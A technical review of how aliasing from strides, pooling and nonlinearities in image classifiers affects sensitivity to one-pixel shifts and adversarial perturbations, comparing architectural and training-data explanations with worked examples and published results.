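# Aliasing in neural networks as a cause of fragility to shifts and adversarial attacks

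## Sampling, aliasing and shift invariance

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a category such as "golf ball". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of numerical operations (layers). Training adjusts the constants in these operations (weights) until the network labels a large collection of example pictures correctly. Most of these networks shrink the grid as they process it. For example, a network may take a 224×224 grid of pixels and work on a 7×7 grid in its last layers, with many numbers at each position. Shrinking the grid saves memory and computation, and it lets each position in a late layer draw on a wide area of the picture.

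Careless shrinking turns patterns that are too fine for the new grid into coarser patterns that the original signal never contained. This error is called aliasing. For example, a striped shirt in a badly reduced photograph shows broad false bands. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of wheels in films that seem to spin backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second. The textbook remedy is to blur before shrinking, but most modern image networks omit this step. Some researchers think this omission is why a network's answer can change when the picture moves by a single pixel or when an attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels.

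### Spatial frequency and the sampling theorem

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance in a striped pattern. On a pixel grid the natural unit is cycles per sample, so stripes that repeat every eight pixels have a frequency of 1/8. Any row of pixels is a sum of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and its spectrum lists how much of each wave the row contains. Low frequencies carry broad shading, while sharp edges, fine texture and pixel noise need high frequencies.

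According to the sampling theorem, samples capture a continuous signal completely if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency. Half the sampling rate is called the Nyquist frequency. For an image with one sample per pixel, it is 1/2 cycle per sample, which is the frequency of pixels that alternate between black and white.

The signal's frequencies must be strictly below the Nyquist frequency, 1/2 cycle per sample. A wave at exactly that frequency crosses zero once per sample. If the grid falls on the crossings, every sample is zero and the wave disappears, but shifting the grid by half a sample makes the same wave appear at full strength. Below the Nyquist frequency, the samples determine the whole curve regardless of the grid's position.

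### What subsampling does to a spectrum

Subsampling by a stride s keeps every s-th value and throws the rest away: y[m] = x[sm]. Let ω stand for frequency in radians per sample, so that one full cycle is 2π and the Nyquist frequency is π. If X is the spectrum of the original signal and Y that of the subsampled one, then

Y(ω) = (1/s) Σₖ X((ω − 2πk)/s), with k running from 0 to s − 1.

The derivation in the lecture notes *Downsampling* has two steps. The first sets to zero all the values that subsampling will discard, which is the same as multiplying the signal by a train of spikes, one every s samples. This train is an average of s waves at evenly spaced frequencies. Multiplying a signal by a wave shifts its spectrum, so the result is an average of s copies of the spectrum X, each shifted 2π/s further than the last. The second step deletes the zeroed samples, which moves the remaining values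 closer together and stretches the frequency axis by a factor of s.

This does harm only if the copies overlap. If the original signal has no frequencies at or above π/s, the copies don't overlap, and the subsampled signal still determines the original. Otherwise, high frequencies from one copy add to low frequencies from another. The standard solution, given in Bouman's lecture notes *Digital Image Processing* (2024), is to remove the frequencies above π/s before subsampling. A low-pass filter removes or weakens high frequencies, which blurs an image.

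Take a cosine at 3/8 cycle per sample and subsample it by 2. The new grid can only represent frequencies below 1/4 cycle per old sample, so this wave is too fine for it. Here are its values next to those of a much slower wave, at 1/8 cycle per old sample:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine at 3/8 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
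| Cosine at 1/8 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

Both rows are 1, 0, −1, 0 at the even positions, which are the ones kept. In the new units, the fast wave becomes cos(3πm/2), which equals cos(πm/2) for every whole number m, a wave at 1/4 cycle per new sample. Later layers therefore receive the same values whichever wave was the input. Blurring afterwards does not help, because the false wave is at a frequency that a real signal could also have.

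The false wave also moves in the wrong direction, a spatial version of the wheel that appears to spin backward. When the fast cosine shifts one pixel to the right, the surviving values become −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71, which are the values of the slow wave shifted three pixels to the left.

### The layers of an image network

The main operation in a convolutional network is the convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, often 3×3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, and a layer produces many feature maps, one for each set of weights. A convolution is usually followed by a nonlinearity, a function that acts on each value separately. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Pooling layers summarize small windows of a feature map, by taking the largest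 value in each (max-pooling) or the mean (average pooling). Near the end, many networks apply global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean. A final layer then turns these means into a score for each class.

Convolution and pooling layers often have a stride, meaning that the window moves s positions at a time instead of one. As Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) state in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, any strided layer is equivalent to a dense layer (the same operation at every position) followed by subsampling. The two are equivalent because the strided window computes the same values as the dense one at the positions it visits and skips the others.

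In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) apply the filter [1, 0, 1] to an example row that is zero except for a 1 and a 2 in the middle, and then shift the row's contents to the right.

| Shift of the input | Dense output | Output with stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

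When the input shifts, the dense output shifts with it. Shifting the input by one changes the strided output from a pair of ones to a pair of twos. The ones return only when the input has shifted by two, a full stride, and they are then one place further along.

Max-pooling behaves the same way. In Zhang's example, the signal is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and max-pooling with a window and stride of 2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1. With a stride of 1 and a window that wraps around at the end, max-pooling the original signal gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The two stride-2 outputs are the even-numbered and odd-numbered entries of this sequence, counting from zero.

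Nonlinearities can cause aliasing even without subsampling, because they can create new frequencies. Squaring a cosine produces a wave at twice its frequency, and the sharp corner in the ReLU produces frequencies with no upper limit. Some of these are too high for the feature map's grid to represent, so they alias immediately. A convolution with stride 1 does not cause this problem, since it can strengthen or weaken the frequencies already in a signal but cannot create new ones. A network is alias-free only if no layer, strided or not, creates frequencies that its output grid cannot represent.

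Vision transformers, the other main family of image networks, begin with a very large stride. A typical one cuts a 224×224 image into 196 non-overlapping patches of 16×16 pixels and multiplies the 768 color values of each patch by the same weight matrix to get one vector per patch. This is a convolution with a 16×16 window and a stride of 16. The grid of patches has a Nyquist frequency of only 1/32 cycle per pixel, so any part of the convolution's output that varies faster than that will alias. Later layers exchange information between patches through attention, but they receive only the samples that the first step kept. Some convolutional networks start similarly. ConvNeXt, which *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) modifies, opens with a 4×4 convolution of stride 4.

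### Equivariance, invariance and two kinds of shift

An operation f is shift-equivariant if shifting its input only shifts its output by the corresponding amount, that is, f(shift(x)) = shift(f(x)). It is shift-invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged, that is, f(shift(x)) = f(x). A classifier should be invariant, since moving a golf ball one pixel to the left doesn't change what it is. The layers inside the classifier only need to be equivariant, provided that global average pooling follows. Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* If shifting the image only shifts the feature map, the sum of the feature map's values stays the same.

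This argument fails when a layer has a stride greater than 1. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) uses the subsampling formula to give the spectra of a signal's even and odd samples. Setting ω to zero gives the sum of each set. With stride 2, the kept values add up to (X(0) + X(π))/2 for the original signal and (X(0) − X(π))/2 after a shift of one pixel, where X(0) is the sum of the signal and X(π) is the sum with alternating signs. The two totals agree only when X(π), an aliased term, is zero. In Zhang's max-pooling example, the totals are 2 and 4.

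When a layer has a stride, the corresponding shift of its output can be a fraction of a sample. If the input moves by one pixel and the stride is 2, the output should move by half a sample, but a grid has no half positions. Michaeli and colleagues define fractional shifts by treating the samples as points on a continuous curve, the only one through them whose frequencies all lie below the Nyquist frequency. They then shift the curve by the required fraction and sample it again. Under this definition, a strided layer can be exactly equivariant, but only if it does not alias.

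Real images have edges, so a shift must also specify what happens there. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. No information is lost, and if the convolutions also wrap around, any change in the output comes from the network rather than from new picture content. However, the result can look unrealistic, since a strip of sky may end up under a lawn. On a uniform background, as in many medical images, a cyclic shift looks the same as a real one. A crop shift moves the crop window within a larger image. For ImageNet photographs, researchers usually resize each picture to 256×256 and cut out a 224×224 window. Moving that window one pixel to the right drops the leftmost column and adds a new one on the right, much as turning a camera slightly would. No design can guarantee invariance to every crop shift, because a large enough shift may push the object out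 of the frame.

### Measuring sensitivity to shifts

Three measures recur in the experiments, and the literature does not name them uniformly.

Consistency is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under a random shift. Zhang compares two random shifts of the same image, while *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) compares a shifted image with the original. Azulay and Weiss report the complement, the probability that the top prediction changes.

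Worst-case consistency is the share of images whose output stays the same under *every* shift in a given set. Shifman and Weiss call it "adversarial robustness", which is easy to confuse with robustness to pixel attacks. Worst-case consistency can never exceed consistency over the same set of shifts, and it can be far lower. If there are ten allowed shifts and each image fails under exactly one of them, consistency is 90% and worst-case consistency is zero. The output doesn't have to be a class. Shifman and Weiss also use the network's internal description of an image to search for the most similar picture among 1,300 others, and check whether the result stays the same after a shift.

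Neither measure takes correctness into account, so a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly consistent. Worst-case shift accuracy counts only the images that the network classifies correctly under every shift in the set. Michaeli and colleagues call this "adversarial accuracy". Its value depends heavily on whether the set contains only whole-pixel shifts or also half-pixel and finer ones.

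### Adversarial attacks on pixels

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker tailors the alteration to that image and, in the strongest ("white-box") setting, knows all of the network's weights.

Researchers cap the size of the alteration to keep it faint. An L∞ bound of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. An L2 bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. One change can be larger than another in L∞ but smaller in L2. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, altering every value of a 224×224 color image by 1/255 gives a change of size 1/255 in L∞ and about 1.5 in L2. Turning one value from 0 to 1 gives a change of size 1 in both, which is the maximum for L∞.

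The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack that changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the network's error. It finds the direction for each pixel by computing the gradient of the error.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the allowed range, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. PGD is usually much stronger than FGSM because it can adjust its direction as the slope of the error changes.

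Adversarial training generates attacked images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, for example, attack half the images in each training batch and leave the other half clean. In 2022 they described adversarial training as the strongest current defense.

Robust accuracy is the share of images the network still classifies correctly after an attack of bounded size. The measured value is an upper limit on the true value, since a better attack might succeed where FGSM or PGD failed.

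Shifts and pixel attacks are different threats, even though both can be invisible to a person. Moving a fine checkerboard by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is more than any ordinary L∞ or L2 bound would permit. An attacker who can only shift the image has a limited number of positions to try and needs no knowledge of the network to try them, while a pixel attacker can adjust some 150,000 values independently. A network could therefore resist one threat and fail badly against the other, and aliasing might explain much of one weakness and little of the other. So the question of why networks fail under small shifts should be treated separately from the question of why they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

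## The view that network architecture causes the failures under small shifts

According to the architectural view, a one-pixel shift can change a network's answer because the network subsamples feature maps that still contain frequencies above the new grid's Nyquist frequency. Once a stride exceeds 1, the design does not guarantee invariance to shifts, and the network has only as much as it learns in training. Azulay and Weiss made this argument most fully for image classifiers, and later authors still hold it. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) calls stride "the root of the issue", and *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) traces the loss of invariance to aliasing in both downsampling and nonlinear layers.

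### Shiftability

The argument is older than modern image networks. Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, studied the same problem in wavelet transforms, which split a signal into bands of coarser and finer detail and subsample each band. Their test signal matched one of the transform's building blocks, so only one coefficient was nonzero. When they moved the signal one sample to the right, its energy spread over many coefficients in several bands. No information was lost, because the aliasing errors cancel when the bands are recombined, but the contents of a single band were quite different after the shift.

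Simoncelli and colleagues concluded that one "cannot literally expect translation invariance" from convolution and subsampling, except for shifts that are multiples of every subsampling factor in the system. They proposed a weaker property called shiftability. A subsampled feature map is shiftable if a fixed interpolation rule can recover the discarded responses from those that remain. This is possible exactly when the sampling does not alias, so shiftability is another form of the sampling theorem. They also proved that a convolution followed by subsampling is shiftable if and only if, for every input, the sum of the squares of the kept values stays constant as the input shifts.

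*Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* applies max-pooling, with a window and stride of 2, to the ramp 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The output is 1, 3, 5, …, and after a one-pixel shift of the input it is 2, 4, 6, …. The second sequence is not a shifted copy of the first, so literal equivariance fails. The paper uses the example only to show the harm that stride does, but the second sequence is also just what a shift of half an output sample should produce, since 2 is halfway between 1 and 3, and 4 is halfway between 3 and 5. Interpolation recovers the skipped values because the ramp changes steadily. Stride does lasting harm only where the signal varies too quickly for interpolation to work.

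An ordinary wavelet transform keeps exactly as many coefficients as the signal has samples, but Simoncelli and colleagues had to keep more to make their transform shiftable. They also found that shiftability in position conflicts with shiftability in scale. Shiftability in position requires filters with a narrow range of frequencies, which spread widely in space, while shiftability in scale requires filters that are compact in space. A transform that subsamples both position and scale therefore cannot be shiftable in both.

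### How often pretrained networks fail

Azulay and Weiss tested three pretrained networks that were standard in 2018 and 2019, VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used four protocols to make pairs of images that differ by one pixel of movement or size:

- **Crop:** move the crop window by one pixel.
- **Black background:** shrink the photograph, paste it onto a black canvas and move it by one pixel.
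- **Filled background:** do the same, but fill the canvas around the photograph with colors taken from nearby pixels.
- **Scale:** leave the small photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel.

A single random step changed the top prediction for about 6% of images under the crop protocol and for nearly 30% when a small photograph moved on a black background. In an earlier version of the paper, Azulay and Weiss moved 200 photographs one pixel at a time. For about 28% of the photographs, the correct class entered or left the network's five most likely answers at least once. They also found that InceptionResNetV2's score for the correct class dropped abruptly in a BBC film, between frames in which a polar bear hardly moves.

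In principle, some of the 6% could be a response to the new scenery at the edge of the crop. This can't explain the failures on the pasted photographs, which stay whole. The sampling argument concerns shifts, not the size changes in the scale protocol. Even a network without strides has no guarantee against a change in size, so some of the failures under that protocol would presumably remain if aliasing were completely eliminated.

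The gap between 6% and 30% is hard to explain by architecture alone, since the same networks with the same strides produced both figures. Azulay and Weiss attribute it to photographer's bias, the tendency of training photographs to show their subject centered and at a typical size. In their view, the architecture removes the guarantee of invariance, and the training data determine which images the network still handles well.

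### From dense feature maps to strided ones

Azulay and Weiss extend their proof about global pooling from dense feature maps to subsampled ones, provided these are shiftable. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the stride keeps. Shiftability means that

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed interpolation curve. Summing over every x and swapping the order of the two sums gives

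Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

K is the same for every i, because sliding the curve to another kept position does not change its total. A shift does not change the left side, which is the sum of the dense map, so the sum of the kept values also stays the same, although the individual values change.

Without shiftability, moving an object by one pixel can change the pooled value of a "part detector". Suppose a detector for a dog's nose gives 1 at the exact pixel where the nose is and 0 everywhere else. A stride of 2 keeps only the even pixels, so moving the dog by one pixel switches the pooled value between 1 and 0. A blurrier detector that gives ¼, ½, ¼ around the nose would contribute ½ in both cases, because the stride keeps either the middle value or the two outer ones.

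The feature maps of real networks show a similar contrast. When Azulay and Weiss moved a picture of a dog, the blurry final maps of VGG16 shifted roughly with it, and their sum hardly changed. The sharper final maps of ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 responded to the dog at some positions and not at all at another.

Strides multiply through a network, so the subsampling factor of the last layers can be large. Azulay and Weiss put it at 45 for InceptionResNetV2, which would leave exact invariance for only 1 in 45², or 2,025, translations. That factor looks too high. The Keras code, *inception resnet v2*, has five successive stages with a stride of 2, which gives a factor of 32. This fits the grid sizes that Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues (2016) give in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*, which shrink from 35×35 to 17×17 to 8×8. Dividing the 299-pixel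 input by the final 8 positions gives about 37, but the excess over 32 comes from layers that trim the edges. With a factor of 32, exact invariance would hold for 1 in 1,024 translations, which hardly weakens the argument.

However, the fraction describes a guarantee and is little guide to how often predictions change. Mouton and colleagues note that a subsampling factor of s allows up to s² different outputs for one image, not counting shifted copies. If those outputs are nearly the same, the predicted class will usually stay the same, as it did for about 94% of images under the crop protocol.

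### Why a correct blur is not enough

A low-pass filter before each stride would be enough if every later layer were linear. A nonlinearity, however, can bring back the frequencies that the filter removed. Azulay and Weiss demonstrate this with a single bright pixel in two positions, one pixel apart:

| Step | Bright pixel at position 3 | Bright pixel at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
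| After blurring with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| After subsampling by 2 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| Sum of the kept values | 8 | 8 |
| Sum after a threshold at 5 | 0 | 6 |

The blur works as intended up to the fourth row. Then the threshold removes both 4s on the left but keeps the 6 on the right, so the sums are no longer equal. The printed results, 0 and 6, come from a threshold that leaves values above 5 unchanged. A ReLU with a bias of −5 would subtract 5 first and give 0 and 1, which leads to the same conclusion.

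The threshold can come before or after the subsampling with the same result, because it acts on each value separately. Applying it first, to the blurred signal on the dense grid, removes everything except the peak of 6. This undoes the blur and leaves a spike as sharp as the nose detector's response, at an odd position in one case and an even position in the other.

The example is flawed because [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] is an imperfect low-pass filter. The kept values have equal sums, but their squares add up to 32 on the left and 38 on the right. The blurred and subsampled signal was therefore not shiftable by the test of Simoncelli and colleagues, even before the threshold. This leaves open whether a better filter would have prevented the failure.

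Azulay and Weiss rule this out in an appendix, using an ideal filter that removes everything above the new Nyquist frequency. With one alignment, the kept values are a single 1 surrounded by zeros. With the other, they are two values of about 0.64 in the middle, −0.21 on each side, and smaller values of alternating sign farther out. Both sequences sum to 1, and so do their squares. A threshold between 0.64 and 1 still keeps the spike in the first sequence but removes everything in the second.

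The same reasoning applies to a stack of layers. Subsampling early and then applying several layers gives the same result as applying those layers on the dense grid, with their weights spaced s pixels apart, and subsampling at the end. So even if the signal is smooth when it reaches the stride, the feature map is shiftable only if everything the later layers compute also stays below that stride's Nyquist frequency. Whether it does depends on the learned weights and biases, which is how Azulay and Weiss explain why Zhang's blur layers reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

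### The effect of depth

If strides and nonlinearities both do damage, the damage should build up from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss tested this with readouts, which predict the class from the features of an intermediate layer. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the predictions from early layers, and that share rose with depth.

The earlier version of the paper measured feature maps directly, by counting how often the sum of a randomly chosen map changed by more than 20% of its mean as the input moved. The sum of a shiftable map would never change this much. In ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, such changes became more common in the deeper layers.

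These results fit the architectural view but do not show that aliasing is the cause, since deeper layers also have more specialized features and come after more nonlinearities. Comparing networks gives even weaker evidence. Azulay and Weiss point out that VGG16, the most stable of the three networks in their early tests, has 5 pooling operations in 16 layers, while ResNet50 has 1 among 50 intermediate layers and InceptionResNetV2 has 5 among 134. They treat pooling as a blur, but VGG16's strided max-pooling also aliases, and the three networks differ in many other ways.

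The proof about global pooling also does not apply to VGG16, because VGG16 ends in fully connected layers. These layers have a separate weight for each position in each feature map, so a shift could change the network's answer even if the feature map were perfectly equivariant.

### What happens when the architecture changes

In the cleanest experiment, Azulay and Weiss compared two small networks, one that subsampled with strides and one that did no subsampling. Both resembled the early image classifier AlexNet and were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 color images in ten classes. Both reached an accuracy of about 0.8, but only the network without strides was exactly invariant to translation. It stayed invariant when they resized the test images and placed them on a black background, although it had not been trained on images of that size.

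Both networks were trained on the same dataset, so the data alone cannot explain why the strided one fails. The result also shows that a network can be exactly invariant without losing accuracy, at least on small images. At full ImageNet resolution, a network that kept a 224×224 grid to the end, instead of shrinking it to 7×7, would have to process 1,024 times as many positions in its last layers, which Azulay and Weiss did not consider feasible.

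Another experiment separates the effect of subsampling from that of fully connected layers. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added global average pooling to VGG-16 in several ways. They tested the variants on 160 ImageNet classes, shifting the images by up to 50 pixels in each direction and tiling them to fill the gaps, which amounts to a cyclic shift. Averaged over all shifts, the baseline lost 9 percentage points of accuracy compared with unshifted images. A variant that replaced the fully connected block with global average pooling and one small final layer lost 6 points, and one that also pooled features from earlier stages lost 5.

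Fully connected layers thus seem to account for a substantial part of VGG-16's sensitivity, and Alabau-Bosque and colleagues consider them its main source. They attribute a residual, periodic part to aliasing in the pooling layers. To isolate it, they trained a simple network with global average pooling on handwritten digits and set the size of an earlier pooling layer to 2, 3 or 4 pixels. Accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size and dipped in between. This is strong evidence for an architectural cause, because the digits were the same each time and only the pooling grid changed.

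Mouton and colleagues found that stride can make a network's output more stable under shifts. They shifted images by up to 10 pixels and compared the output before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. On CIFAR-10, with 5×5 max-pooling windows, the similarity rose from 0.618 without subsampling to 0.791 with a total subsampling factor of 8. With 2×2 windows, it fell from 0.630 to 0.610.

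Their explanation is that stride has two effects. It alters the values that remain after subsampling, which makes the output less stable, but it also makes the feature map move less, turning an eight-pixel shift of the image into a shift of one position. When neighboring values are similar, as they are after pooling over a large window, the values change little and the reduced movement has the larger effect. The finding is consistent with Azulay and Weiss's proof, because movement affects the output only if the final layer treats positions differently, which global pooling does not. Removing strides from a network without global pooling can therefore make its output less stable.

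### Whether training removes the aliasing

A strided convolution need not alias, because its own filter can do the blurring. *Walrus* (2025), which presents a model for simulating fluids and other continuous physical systems, gives a formula that makes this plain. If a convolution with filter g turns N input samples u into M output samples y, and P = N/M, then

ŷ[k] = ĝ[k] û[k] + Σⱼ ĝ[k + jM] û[k + jM], with j running from 1 to P − 1,

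where the hats denote spectra. The first term is the wave that belongs at frequency k of the new grid, and the sum contains the aliases. Each alias comes multiplied by the filter's response at its original frequency. If training drove those responses to zero, the aliases would vanish. Azulay and Weiss acknowledge this possibility and would even expect training on randomly shifted crops to encourage such filters. The failures they measured suggest that training does not go far enough.

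*Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* (Cosme-Clifford, 2026) provides more direct evidence from audio. It examines the encoders of EnCodec and DAC, which compress sound, and Stable Audio, which generates it. Each encoder uses a stack of strided convolutions to turn a waveform into a much shorter sequence of vectors. EnCodec's strides of 2, 4, 5 and 8 multiply to 320, so its encoder reduces 48,000 samples per second to 150 vectors per second.

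At that rate, stacked strides map different input frequencies to the same latent frequency, meaning the frequency in the encoder's output. Tones at 200 and 350 Hz both become 50 Hz, because each is 50 more than a multiple of 150. Musical notes are especially vulnerable because their overtones are multiples of one fundamental frequency. All the overtones of a 75 Hz note would map to just two latent frequencies, 0 and 75 Hz.

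Cosme-Clifford used only the strides to predict what share of a signal's tones would collapse in this way, then ran 643 synthetic signals through the trained encoders. The predicted averages were 28–31% and the measured averages were 31–35%, with a correlation of about 0.99 across signals. The match implies that none of the three encoders had learned an effective blur, which would have removed the high tones before they could fold.

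The percentages depend on the choice of signals, many of which had fundamental frequencies in simple ratios to the encoder's output rate, where collapse is heaviest. Two tones with the same latent frequency may also remain distinguishable, because an encoder has many output channels (1,024 in DAC) and the tones may excite them in different proportions. The measurement compared only the positions of spectral peaks, not these proportions. An audio encoder's output must also suffice to reconstruct the sound, which favors letting high frequencies through. An image classifier, by contrast, can discard fine detail that does not help identify the object, so whether it learns to do so depends more on its training images.

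## The view that training data cause the failures under small shifts

A strided network's architecture guarantees invariance to only a few special shifts, yet the network's answer usually stays the same under other small shifts too. Researchers who emphasize training data infer that networks learn most of their invariance and fail where the training set lacked suitable examples. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reached this conclusion early, from experiments on handwritten digits. In those experiments, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as crops from random positions) mattered more than the choice of architecture.

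In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) compared trained and untrained versions of a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a vision transformer. They measured how much shifting an image changed each network's internal representation of it, relative to the difference between the representations of two unrelated images. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts, and standard augmentation added only a little more invariance. The transformer was slightly more invariant than ResNet18, but this was already true before training, so data can't explain that difference.

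ResNet18 classified 63.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly when trained without augmentation, and 69.1% when the training images were shifted by up to 30% of their width and height. This improvement suggests that convolution provides less shift invariance than is often assumed, because a network that already ignored position would presumably have gained less from seeing the same images in different positions.

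### Invariance for any pattern or only for familiar ones

Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copies. One example is a classifier that uses only the strength of each frequency in the image, which a cyclic shift doesn't change. A partially invariant system does this only for patterns that resemble its training examples. Their example is a support vector machine, a classifier that compares each input with stored training examples. If its training set includes shifted copies, its output stays the same for shifts of those examples but not necessarily for shifts of other patterns.

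Ordinary training rewards only partial invariance, because a network can reach zero training error by giving the right answer for every shifted copy of its training images, whatever it does with other images. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) similarly contrasts augmentation, which only encourages invariance on the training distribution, with built-in invariance, which holds exactly for any weights.

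Azulay and Weiss also warn that full invariance to shifts may make a network less accurate. If the photographs in a dataset nearly always show the subject in the same place, position is informative, and a fully invariant network cannot use it.

### Photographer's bias

Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centered close-ups of the dog's face. Statistical tests across ImageNet's categories also showed strong biases in the position and size of objects. A network can therefore do well in training while being invariant only to small movements of large, centered dogs.

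To test whether this matters, they varied the size of the pasted photographs in their one-pixel tests. The top prediction changed about 10% of the time when the photograph was about 220 pixels wide, close to the networks' standard input size, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels in the more modern networks.

The architectural view could explain part of this increase. In a smaller photograph, the dog's eyes cover fewer pixels, so the details that identify the dog have higher spatial frequencies and are more likely to alias. A one-pixel shift also moves the dog by a larger fraction of its size.

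In a second experiment, which avoided resizing, Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 center-cropped validation images and used ResNet50's internal features to find the ten most similar training images for each. They called an image typical if its average similarity to those ten was high. Shifting the crop by one pixel almost never changed the prediction for the most typical images, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. All three networks they tested showed the same pattern.

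Azulay and Weiss also checked whether atypical images are simply hard, with two classes so nearly tied that any disturbance can reverse their order. They measured the average change in the probability of the top class, which near-ties don't inflate, and it followed the same pattern. They also found that one network's confidence in an image predicts how stable other networks are on it, but less well than typicality does.

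The experiment shows only a correlation. Many of the atypical images contain a distant object or several objects at once, so fine detail could again be part of the reason. Experiments that change the training images and keep the architecture the same give better evidence.

### What augmentation achieves

Azulay and Weiss trained three ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on shrunken images placed at random positions on a black background, and one on enlarged, cropped images. Augmentation made predictions more stable, but mainly for the transformations used in training. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that the networks had learned a general rule about shifts.

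Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran a harder test with larger shifts. They tried five horizontal and five vertical positions for each image, shifting it by up to about 10% of its width (3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet). The figures below are worst-case accuracies over these positions. In the last column, a black border keeps the whole photograph in view.

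| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet with black border |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | 46.1% | 45.2% | 8.9% |
| Standard random crops | 66.2% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Random shifts and rotations | 79.0% | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| Worst of ten random shifts and rotations | 83.0% | 61.2% | not reported |

Random crops alone added 15 to 20 percentage points in each column with no change in the architecture, which is strong evidence that the training data matter. However, more augmentation did not always help. In the middle column, random shifts and rotations did much worse than standard crops. They also reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%, while accuracy on randomly shifted photographs was 70.3%. Because the network did better on shifted photographs than on unaltered ones, it had probably adapted to the look of its training images, which included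 black edges, instead of learning to ignore position.

The last row of the table comes from a different training procedure. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations and trained on the one that gave the largest error. On ImageNet, this raised worst-case accuracy under combined shifts and rotations from 31.4% to 52.8% without reducing accuracy on unaltered photographs, while ordinary augmentation raised it only to 32.9%. On CIFAR-10, however, ordinary augmentation raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%. What a network learns about shifts therefore depends on how training uses altered images as well as on whether it includes them.

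The evenly spaced grid had steps of about 12 pixels on ImageNet, so these results are weak evidence about one-pixel shifts. They do show that accuracy can still drop sharply after training with augmentation. On the black-bordered images, where shifts remove nothing from the picture, the accuracy of the network trained with random shifts and rotations fell from 64.6% without a shift to 45.3% in the worst case.

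In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) obtained better results for augmentation. Gunasekar put a plain 8-pixel border around each CIFAR image, trained networks on centered pictures and tested them with the picture at each of the 289 possible positions. The networks included ResNet-18 with and without Zhang's blur layers, the vision transformer CaiT, and ResMLP, which consists mainly of fully connected layers.

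Without augmentation, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% at the center to 81.8% at the worst position. Changing how the network rescales its feature values reduced this loss from 9 points to 3.5, so parts of the architecture other than strides also matter. In the networks without standard convolutional layers, accuracy dropped by as much as 30–50%.

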